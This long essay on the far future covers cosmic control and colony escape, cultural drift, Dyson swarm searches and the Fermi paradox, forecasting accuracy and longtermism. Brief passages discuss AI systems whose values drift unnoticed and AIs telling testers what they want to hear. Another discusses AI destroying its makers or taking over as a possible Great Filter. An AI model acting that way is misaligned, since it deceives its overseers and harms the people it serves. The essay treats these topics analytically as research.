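A central authority would have most to fear from its own colonies. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a single colony that escapes and starts to expand could undo the authority's success everywhere else. The formula for permanent states shows how serious this is. If there are N colonies and each has a chance e of escaping in a year, the rate of leaving the controlled state is roughly:

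q = N × e

If each of a billion colonies had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of escaping an authority's control, one would escape on average about once every thousand years. For control to last a billion years on average, the authority would have to reduce each colony's yearly risk to one in a billion billion.

Hanson therefore expects a strong world government to be tempted to ban interstellar settlement. That would keep N small, but a civilisation that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had settled other stars. The government could instead send only colonists who would never want to rebel, and MacAskill's designed successors might fit that description. Hanson once imagined a government that kept its colonists' personalities nearly identical for a million years, as the opposite extreme to a free-for-all. But colonists that similar might all share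 the same weakness, in which case one new idea could lead many of them to rebel at once.

### Cultural drift

Hanson has since developed a different reason to doubt that today's values will last. In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that culture evolves well only when many different cultures exist, unsuccessful ones disappear, and neither the environment nor the cultures themselves change too quickly. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon removed those that stopped working. Now a single elite culture dominates, cultures rarely die, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

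Under these conditions, Hanson expects norms to drift until they harm the societies that hold them. His clearest example is falling fertility. He thinks that if current trends continue, the world's population and economy will shrink, and small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, will take over. A group that doubles every 20 years grows about 33,000-fold in three centuries. Hanson expects these groups to become rich and peaceful, and then their norms to drift too.

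Under this forecast, values would keep changing, and selection would occasionally remove those that had become too harmful to the cultures holding them, so there would be neither lock-in nor moral convergence. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which Hanson argued that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same holds for cultures. The extension to cultures is uncertain, because cultures borrow from one another far more freely than species do.

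Artificial minds could lessen cultural drift or make it worse. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson sees no reason for them to drift at a very different rate from humans if they inherit the human mix of caution and admiration for reformers. But he expects fearful humans to control them strictly, at least for a while. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (Overcoming Bias), where he argues that market competition between AI systems might be strong enough to weed out harmful norms, unless people grew so fond of AI that they protected it from the market or feared it too much to let it compete freely.

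Hanson's solution would bring back the problem that worried Bostrom, since the values that survive in a market may be ones nobody wants. It would also remove the authority that might have preserved better values.

### What evidence could separate these views?

Researchers can observe artificial minds as they learn, though they can't observe a civilisation for a million years. Westover and Khandelwal helped write a scenario for the Redwood Research blog about an AI with long-term memory. The AI sometimes revises its values deliberately after thinking about moral philosophy, and sometimes finds that its attitude to something like democracy has changed for reasons it doesn't know. The rival views imply different outcomes for many such systems.

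| View | What happens to their values | What happens to leading powers |
|---|---|---|
| Early stabilisation | They stay put, or owners can reliably restore them | Each period of control buys a longer one |
| Moral convergence | They grow more alike, even from very different starts | Who leads matters less if leaders reflect |
| Drift and selection | They wander, or move towards whatever spreads | Rivals or internal decay end their control |

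To test for convergence, researchers could give AI systems different values, let them reflect separately for a long time, and check whether their views had moved closer together. Agreement between systems that had all learned from the same human writing would be weak evidence, because they would start with much in common. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems had very different training and acted on their new views even when that meant giving up one of their original goals. Requiring them to act would rule out systems that merely said what their testers hoped to hear.

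Researchers can also study drift faster in software minds than in human institutions. A hundred minds running at a thousand times human speed could accumulate 100,000 subjective years of experience in one year of testing. If none of them drifted, and their failures were independent, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of drift was below about 3 in 100,000 per subjective year. The test would be useful only to the extent that it exposed the minds to surprises, since a mind that met nothing new would have little reason to change.

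The dispute about foom may be settled sooner. If MacAskill is right, the leading country or alliance will pull further ahead if AI begins to do most AI research. If its rivals instead keep up through several years of very rapid progress, an early takeover will look much less likely, and the case for expecting so much to be decided this century will depend mainly on treaties, designed minds and the first claims to space.

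## What does the absence of visible alien machines tell us?

Laboratory tests of artificial minds are short and involve only minds that humans made. The only outside evidence of what such minds do over millions of years would come from other civilisations that had built them, and astronomers have not found any such civilisations.

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The Fermi question is why humans see no sign of other civilisations, given the age and size of the universe. Self-replicating probes could settle the Milky Way in tens of millions of years, and the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart concluded that humanity must be alone in it.

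### Would aliens be machines?

Dick based his claim that most intelligence is post-biological on three premises:

1. Civilisations could be very old. The first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the oldest civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old, or four to five billion in the Milky Way.
2. Technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
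3. In the long run, cultural change overtakes biological evolution and produces minds that biology could not.

The first premise is fairly safe as a claim about what the age of the stars allows. The second rests on a single case, humanity, which has had radio for little more than a century. Dick gets his figure of one biological civilisation in a million by dividing a biological phase of about a thousand years by a lifetime of a billion years.

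Even if most civilisations died young, though, post-biological ones could be the majority. Suppose 99% die after 500 years, still biological, and 1% become post-biological after 1,000 years and last a billion years. If new civilisations appear at a steady rate, only about one in 20,000 of those alive at any moment will be biological, because the rare survivors accumulate. Dick's conclusion therefore requires only that a few civilisations last and that those few are machines. The second condition depends on the third premise, and so on his doubtful Intelligence Principle.

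The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches the same conclusion but relies less on a law of culture. In Motherboard's *The dominant life form in the cosmos is probably superintelligent robots*, she describes her "short window observation" that a society able to send radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she adds that machines can be faster and larger than brains, and guesses that the transition takes only a few hundred years.

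Schneider also asks whether these minds would have any experiences. Humans seem to need consciousness mainly for new tasks that demand attention, and a mind that had already mastered everything might work more efficiently without it. She is more hopeful in her chapter *Alien Minds*, where she judges that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious, though nobody can be certain.

Both arguments project trends on Earth onto other planets. Using their conclusions as evidence about Earth's future would therefore be circular, and only an observation could provide such evidence.

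### Looking for waste heat

Dick thought post-biological minds would have little interest in sending messages to creatures like humans, which would make radio searches a poor way to find them. Waste heat is a better target, because a civilisation that uses energy has to release it as heat whether or not it tries to communicate. A Dyson swarm at 300 K would glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared.

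The largest search of this kind looked for galaxies full of such swarms. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the entire sky at four infrared wavelengths. They reasoned that a civilisation that can build one swarm should also be able to spread through its galaxy, because crossing between stars is easier than enclosing one. Humanity would need about 10¹⁷ times its current area of solar panels to surround the Sun, but the distance to the nearest star is only a few thousand times what its farthest probes have already travelled.

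WISE shows about 100,000 galaxies as more than a point of light. Griffith and his co-authors studied these because dusty stars and very distant galaxies, which can be mistaken for sources of waste heat, mostly appear as points. They started with 202,851 extended-looking sources, removed bad data, crowded regions and obvious stars, and inspected the remaining 75,846 by eye. They then calculated how much of the starlight in the reddest galaxies a civilisation could be turning into heat.

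No galaxy in the sample could be converting more than 85% of its starlight. Only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared that they could have been converting more than 50%, and those include Arp 220, a dusty pair of merging galaxies. If the sample is representative, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 contain a civilisation converting more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight in this way.

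The limit is much weaker for civilisations that capture less starlight. In a dusty spiral galaxy, the dust could hide the heat from swarms surrounding a tenth of the stars. The search would also miss very cold computers, which erase the most bits per joule. At 30 K, a swarm's heat peaks at around 100 micrometres, well beyond WISE's longest band, at 22 micrometres. A cold civilisation would still block starlight, so its galaxy would look dimmer than expected. James Annis looked for that effect in 1999, but in only about a thousandth as many galaxies.

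### The Project Hephaistos candidates

Searches for single Dyson swarms in the Milky Way have produced more excitement. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined WISE data with optical and near-infrared surveys of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. It searched for stars with excess mid-infrared light, then removed those with natural explanations, such as the dust around young stars. Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs, which are small, dim and very common. In each, something at 100–300 K seemed to emit roughly a tenth of the system's light.

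Other astronomers suspected that distant galaxies lay behind the stars. Some galaxies are so full of hot dust that they shine in the mid-infrared but are almost invisible at shorter wavelengths. WISE blurs its two longest-wavelength images over 6 and 12 arcseconds, so it can't separate such a galaxy from a star in front of it. High-resolution radio observations of candidate G showed that its radio source was an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star.

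Ren, Garrett and colleagues then checked the other six candidates, along with three that the project had found later, in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026). They compared each star's precise position with the centre of the infrared glow and searched older, deeper images for faint neighbours. Also in July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues published James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper.

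| Candidates | Evidence of a background galaxy by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images and spectra show one about an arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio observations show an active galaxy |
| B and C | Strong evidence from positions and faint neighbours |
| A | Suggestive, from a radio source almost on top of the star |
| F, H and J | Marginal |
| I | No obvious sign |

A swarm producing the observed heat would orbit so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even to Webb. Webb's images instead showed a galaxy beside each star, and the galaxies' spectra put them billions of light-years away. For candidate D, the star supplied about 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres.

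Candidate D had also looked clean in the archival checks, so candidate I's clean result is weak evidence that the heat comes from candidate I itself. Zackrisson and colleagues think dusty galaxies could explain every candidate in the 2024 list, but nobody has counted faint galaxies of this type well enough to be sure.

They also found a mistake in the original estimate of how often a galaxy would lie close behind a star. A suitable galaxy should lie close behind about 1 star in 80,000. Suazo and colleagues applied that rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. That estimate is too low, because WISE detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy was shining behind them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, which is too high because other checks would have caught many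 of them.

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* mentions another 2024 search, by Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg, that reported 54 candidates. Dust or a background galaxy can also produce the excess infrared light expected from a swarm, so these candidates need the same kind of follow-up.

### What the silence could mean for artificial minds

Suppose the searches keep finding nothing. The possible reasons have very different implications for minds that start on Earth.

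| Explanation | What it would suggest about Earth's artificial minds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations hardly ever arise | Little about their fate, but few or no rivals nearby | Signs that intelligence evolved independently elsewhere |
| Civilisations die early | They will probably die early too, or never get started | One very old civilisation |
| They stay compact in cold places | They may last a long time without spreading far | Waste heat across a whole galaxy |
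| They turn inward | They will shrink and become denser | A civilisation that kept expanding |
| They expand almost as fast as light | Expansion works, but others will claim much of space | Many slowly growing civilisations in view |

Aestivation, or sleeping until the universe is colder, is another way to stay hidden, but the case for it has the problems described earlier.

### Perhaps there is nobody to see

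Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the yearly rate at which suitable stars form, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three factors are the fractions of these planets that go on to develop life, intelligence and detectable technology. L is how long a civilisation stays detectable.

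Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that using a single best guess for each factor gives a misleading estimate of how many civilisations exist. In their made-up example, the chance of a civilisation around each star is the product of nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few low factors can make the product very small.

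Nobody knows how likely life is to start on a suitable planet, and plausible estimates differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges instead of single guesses for such unknowns, and took into account that no sign of aliens has been found. They put the chance that humanity is alone at 53–99.6% for the Milky Way and 39–85% for the observable universe.

Life's start on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily, since every observer lives on a planet where it started. Its early appearance is some evidence that it starts easily, but weaker evidence than it seems. If evolution needed several improbable steps and had only a few billion years for them, the planets where all of them happened would usually have completed the first one early.

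On this account, silence is mostly evidence about the most uncertain factors, which concern the distant past. It adds only a little reason to expect an early end. The numbers depend heavily on how wide a range of estimates someone allows for the origin of life, and finding a second, independent origin in the solar system would change them a great deal.

### Perhaps civilisations die early

In a 1998 essay, Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming an expanding civilisation. The path includes the first living cell, complex cells, intelligence and settlement of other stars. If nobody ever completes this path, at least one stage must be extremely hard, but the absence of visible aliens doesn't show which one. If the hard stage is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves, the main danger is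 still ahead. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless, since life that arose independently there would remove the reassuring explanation that life rarely begins.

The worry that technological civilisations might not last long enough to make contact is older than the term "Great Filter". Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII* traces it to a 1961 paper by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. More recently, the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed AI as the filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) quotes his conclusion that if AI brings disaster before a civilisation can live on several planets, that civilisation's communicating phase lasts only 100–200 years.

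That would explain why there are few civilisations to talk to at any one time. It explains less well why nobody has settled the galaxy, since a single exception could have settled it. If one civilisation had arisen in the Milky Way every century for the past billion years, there would have been 10 million of them, so each one's chance of escaping the filter would have to be around one in 10 million or less.

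AI is also an odd candidate for the filter, because a machine that destroyed its makers would still exist and could spread. To explain the silence, the AI would have to destroy itself too, collapse without its makers, or have no goal of spreading. A successful takeover by an AI that aims to expand therefore does not explain the silence, though a war fought with AI weapons might.

Garrett later suggested a gentler possibility. According to Koberlein in *Don't Blink*, he argued in 2025 that technology changes so quickly that astronomers might be able to recognise another civilisation's signals for only a decade or two. After that, the civilisation could be thriving but unrecognisable. Schneider doubts that anyone can predict the energy needs of a mind millions of years ahead of humanity. Her doubt is a fair warning about what to look for, but a civilisation using most of a star's light would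 still have to release that energy somewhere.

### Perhaps they stay small

Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggested that advanced civilisations care mainly about computing. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, is lower at colder temperatures, so such civilisations would move to the cold outskirts of the galaxy and build compact, efficient communities instead of empires. If so, astronomers who search warm, Earth-like planets would be looking in the wrong places.

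A civilisation may gain little by moving somewhere colder. In the Sun's part of the galaxy, a black object far from any star would settle at just under 4 K, warmed by starlight, dust and the radiation left over from the Big Bang. If only the Big Bang radiation warmed it, it would settle at 2.7 K. The move would therefore cut the minimum energy for erasing a bit by roughly 30%. A civilisation nearer the centre of the galaxy would gain more, but it could often save as much by building larger radiators where it was.

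In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argued that intelligence keeps moving to smaller, denser and more efficient machines, and that advanced civilisations eventually enter something like a black hole. If he is right, signals from young civilisations should disappear one by one as those civilisations mature. The idea has some physical appeal because Lloyd found that a computer stops working in parallel only when it is as compact as a black hole. But nobody knows how to run a computer under those conditions, or how its output would reach anyone outside.

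Neither idea explains why nobody would also collect more matter. A civilisation that prefers dense computers could still build more of them with more stars. Both ideas also require almost everyone to make the same choice. If each civilisation has a 99% chance that none of its members ever expands, ten civilisations would all stay home about 90% of the time, but a thousand would all do so only about one time in 23,000. Staying small is therefore a reasonable explanation if civilisations are scarce, but a weak one if they are common.

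### Perhaps they arrive soon after their light

In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues proposed that expanding civilisations exist but are far away and moving fast. Their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, starts from the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Suppose a planet must pass n hard steps to produce a civilisation. Its chance of finishing by time t is then proportional to tⁿ, as long as that chance is small. With six steps, a planet with ten times as long would be a million times as likely to succeed. Small stars last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear around them in the distant future, long after ours.

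The answer Hanson and his co-authors give is that there is a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from evolving there. Once they have filled the universe, no latecomers can appear. The model has three parameters:

- The number of hard steps, n, comes from major transitions in the history of life on Earth. A middling estimate is about six.
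- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when they begin.
- Their speed comes from the empty sky. If they expanded slowly, astronomers should be able to see huge regions that they had altered.

The fit implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet such a civilisation in 200 million to two billion years. Even 30 million is only about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates light sent today could reach. If so, neighbours would limit the spread of Earth's artificial minds long before the expansion of space did.

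The model also implies that quieter civilisations are rare. If more than about one in 10,000 of them become grabby, humans shouldn't expect even one other civilisation to have ever been active in the Milky Way.

The argument is ingenious, but much of it depends on treating humanity's early appearance as a puzzle. If planets around small stars are rarely habitable, perhaps because flares strip away their air, far fewer civilisations will arise in the long future and our early date is less surprising. The estimate of how common grabby civilisations are also relies on humanity's date alone. In the model, the sky can look empty even when machines fill half the universe, and this result is more secure than any of the specific numbers.

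### Who is left to look?

The absence of visible alien machines is weaker evidence against expanding civilisations than it seems, because of an observer selection effect. If such a civilisation leaves no room for newcomers, humans could not have evolved anywhere it had already taken over, so they would find themselves somewhere untouched even if expanding civilisations existed elsewhere.

This matters most for the Milky Way. Filling the galaxy takes millions of years, a short time compared with its age, so it is nearly always either empty or full. Even if 90% of similar galaxies were full, everyone who evolved naturally would live in one of the others and see an empty galaxy. We can therefore learn little about how often galaxies fill up from Hart's observation that nobody is here.

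Other galaxies are better evidence than our own, because humans would exist whether or not alien machines had filled a galaxy 100 million light-years away. If 90% of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that Griffith and colleagues searched were full of warm Dyson swarms, they should have found around 90,000 such galaxies. Their null result is strong evidence against slow expansion that stops at the edge of each galaxy and uses nearly all the starlight.

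The absence of visible alien machines is much weaker evidence if civilisations also cross between galaxies at close to the speed of light, c. Suppose light from expanding civilisations has reached half of the universe. If each civilisation began at a single point and grew at a constant speed v, it already occupies a share (v/c)³ of the space its light has reached. This calculation ignores overlaps and the expansion of the universe.

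| Expansion speed | Already taken | Free, with a civilisation in view | Free, with nothing in view | Free places that see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.05% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 6% | 44% | 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 49% | 1.5% | 50% | 97% |

In a universe with no other civilisations, every observer would see an empty sky. That makes an empty sky twice as likely in such a universe as in one with slowly expanding civilisations. If the civilisations expand at 99% of light speed, the ratio is only 100 to 97, because the places with the best view of such a civilisation are nearly all inside it. An empty sky is therefore hardly evidence against fast civilisations.

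Philosophers disagree about one step in this calculation, which assumes that observers exist and considers only what they would see. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories under which more observers like them exist. Fast civilisations leave fewer free places for such observers, and under this rule that loss exactly cancels the benefit in the last column, so the ratio returns to two to one at every speed. Bostrom rejects the rule in *Anthropic Bias*, partly because it would make people nearly certain, without looking, that the universe contains enormous numbers of observers.

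The selection effect also gets weaker if machines tend to leave living planets alone. Humans could exist inside the territory of a civilisation that took the asteroids and most of the starlight but kept young biospheres as reserves. We should be able to see that civilisation's works unless it hid them, so an empty sky would again be evidence that it wasn't there.

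## How far can such forecasts be trusted?

Nobody has ever checked a million-year forecast against what happened. The closest evidence comes from forecasts a few decades long, and there is surprisingly little of it.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to assess how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, but could hardly tell. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else would count. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the figures needed to check them.

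Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, unless it is compared with the score of a simple rival method. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser knew of no study that scored a large, varied set of long-range forecasts and avoided these problems.

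A few of his examples can be checked. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and it reached about 370. The level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast rise was roughly a quarter too large. When a quantity changes slowly, a forecast can misjudge the change and still come close to the final value, because most of that value was there at the start. A 1967 forecast was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, to 370,000 megawatts in 2000. The starting figure suggests that this meant nuclear power, and in 2000 the whole world had only about 350,000 megawatts of it.

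### Forecasts over 25 years

The best test so far is much smaller than the subject requires. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

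Each forecast received a Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the 25-year period | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 | 9 |
| Average score of specialists, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
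| Average score of other forecasters, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both the other forecasters and a rule that predicted the average rate of change, even though the rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proliferation specialists' scores barely declined, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while scores for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributed the difference to what he called causal regularity. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, but borders change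 for many different local reasons.

The evidence is thin. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters and 11 of the 34 counted as proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. All five nuclear changes came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which appeared in both rounds. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

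The specialists also gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, while the others gave it 18%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had started. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups nearly agree, at 40% and 42%.

A million years is 40,000 times longer than the longest period scored here. In the study's fitted trends, the average score worsened by about 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons. If those trends stayed linear, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50% after about 45 years, and forecasts about nuclear weapons would reach that point after a little over a century. There's no reason to expect the trends to stay linear, but nothing in the data supports confidence in political forecasts over even a thousand years.

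How far a forecast can be trusted depends on its subject as well as its time span. Astronomers can say roughly what the Sun will be doing in a billion years, because few causes affect it and they understand those causes well. A forecast about how stars burn out therefore deserves far more trust than one about who will govern them, even though both cover the same span.

### Old predictions that have come due

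A few predictions by the writers who founded this subject can be scored, at least in part.

| Prediction | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kardashev, 1964: energy use grows by 1% a year | It has grown by more than 2% a year |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's computing power before 2010 | By his own measure, one did in 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10,000 personal computer performs like a human in forty years | Due in 2028, and open to dispute |
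| Bernal, 1929: people leave Earth by rocket, and craft sail on sunlight | Rockets carried people to space from 1961, and Japan flew a solar sail in 2010 |
| Bernal, 1929: brains live on in cylinders and join into compound minds | Nothing close, but he set no deadline |

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. He put the brain at about 10 trillion operations a second, and in 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine that fast from Apple desktop computers for about $5 million. Graphics cards costing less than a thousand dollars passed that speed in the late 2010s. But no one in 2003 knew how to make such a machine think like a person, so the hardware forecast was little help in predicting when one would. His estimate of the brain's speed was also uncertain. He raised it tenfold in his next book, and *AGI and Lock-in* uses a figure at least a hundred times his first.

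Bernal was right about engineering that followed from known physics, but so far he has been wrong, or very early, about what people would do to their own bodies. He can't be proved wrong, because he gave an even chance and set no deadline. More recent expert forecasts seem to have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

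### How quickly do present differences fade?

Much of the interest in the far future comes from the hope of influencing it, which is harder than predicting it. If competition or moral reflection leads every civilisation to the same outcome, people can foresee that outcome but have no lasting effect on it, just as a marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped. If history is chaotic, present choices may have enormous effects, but nobody can predict what those effects will be.

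In the simplest model of fading, every difference has a constant chance, r, of being cancelled each year. It survives t years with probability e^(−rt), so half of such differences are gone after ln 2 / r years. If r is one in a million, half are gone after about 693,000 years, and only about one in 22,000 is left after ten million years.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) uses this model to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and its benefit would last until something cancelled it.

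Saving a civilisation could stop making a difference if a later catastrophe destroyed it anyway. The reason could also be good news. If humans died out but another intelligent species evolved or arrived, the universe would contain a civilisation either way.

The expected benefit is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

and the integral runs from a thousand years from now until the last stars burn out. Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. Ships spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so n(t) grows roughly with the cube of time while they fill the galaxy.

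Tarsney chose cautious figures. He assumed that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumed an average of only 300 million people per star. The table gives the benefit as a multiple of what the same money achieves in public health. The last column covers the case in which civilisation never leaves the solar system.

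| Yearly chance of cancellation | Half gone after | Benefit if civilisation spreads | Benefit if it stays home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,930 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,300 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 47 million | 0.01 |

Extinction research comes out ahead if the yearly chance of cancellation is below about 1 in 7,400 when civilisation spreads, or 1 in 80 million when it doesn't. The third column rises so steeply because the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so making r ten times smaller can make the benefit ten thousand times larger. Nobody can measure r, so an answer this sensitive to it isn't much of a forecast. Even in the table's most favourable case, though, 99% of the benefit comes within 5.6 million years, so the argument depends on persistence over millions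 of years, not trillions.

Averaging over several possible values of r strengthens the longtermist case, because the lowest values dominate the result. In an example from Thornley's *Summary*, someone gives the spreading model a one-in-a-thousand chance, then gives a low r one chance in a thousand and vast numbers of digital minds one in a million. Extinction research still comes out more than a hundred billion times better. But that result depends on all three assumptions being true together, which has a probability of about one in a trillion, and many philosophers distrust any method in which such tiny probabilities determine the result. Tarsney shares enough of that worry to call his conclusions mixed.

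### The washout argument

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks calculations like this should stop well before a billion years. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he argues on three grounds that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now will have a non-negligible good influence that far ahead.

One argument concerns infinity. If there is even a small chance that an act has infinite good and bad effects, its expected value contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and adding any finite benefit makes no difference. The same problem would undermine the case for giving to a hospital today, unless people stop counting effects at some point, so it is not specific to the far future. Schwitzgebel would accept a cut-off, but replies that anyone who ignores effects after the stars die because those effects are unknowable has no good reason to count effects a billion years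 from now.

His second reason is ignorance. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity, but frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting that long is then 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it. He uses this example to show that anyone can invent such a story and attach numbers to it, but has no way to tell whether it is better than the opposite story.

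Finally, he argues that even if we could make a justified guess about which act is better, the expected effect would be too small to matter. This is the weakest reason, because it depends on how fast effects fade. MacAskill answers that lock-in could make r small enough for some effects to last.

In an earlier blog post, Schwitzgebel had also argued that humanity couldn't survive a million years with a 1% risk of extinction per century. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes the argument and finds it unpersuasive. The arithmetic is right, since the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries at that risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But the argument assumes that the risk never falls. If there is even a 1% chance that the risk soon becomes negligible, the chance of survival rises to nearly 1%. There is no evidence for either 1% figure, which lends some support to his broader complaint about invented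 numbers.

Thorstad (2023), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues more narrowly that long-term effects outweigh short-term ones in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists three reasons: the effects of most acts don't last, people may not be able to predict the effects that do, and the person deciding may never think of the available acts that would improve the far future. In a talk on the paper, Thorstad grants that longtermism probably does apply to a philanthropist free to choose any cause. Longtermism could therefore still apply to a few exceptional decisions, such as what values to give the first machines that can copy themselves, though it would be a poor general rule.

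### Cluelessness

Some effects are large and lasting but impossible to foresee. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road delays the cars behind by a few seconds. The delay can change when a couple conceive a child, and so which child they have. After enough generations, the whole population may consist of different people. Philosophers call the resulting problem cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects of an act may be so much larger than the foreseeable ones that nobody can tell whether the act does good overall.

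In 1903, G. E. Moore wrote that no rational person would act on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* quotes the passage.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that unforeseeable effects don't prevent us from judging the road-crossing case. Suppose an act does 1 unit of foreseeable good, while its unforeseeable effects are equally likely to help or harm, typically by about 1,000 units. The chance that the act does good overall is only 50.04%, but the unforeseeable effects average zero. The expected benefit is therefore still 1 unit, and the foreseeable good can determine whether the act is worth doing.

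She thought the real problem arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Funding research on brain scanning, for example, might let human values survive in emulations, or might help someone build a dangerous AI sooner. If the first outcome is worth 1,000 units and the second is worth −1,000, and the chance of the first could reasonably be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the expected value could be anywhere from −200 to +200, so a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit is too small to settle whether the funding would do more good than harm.

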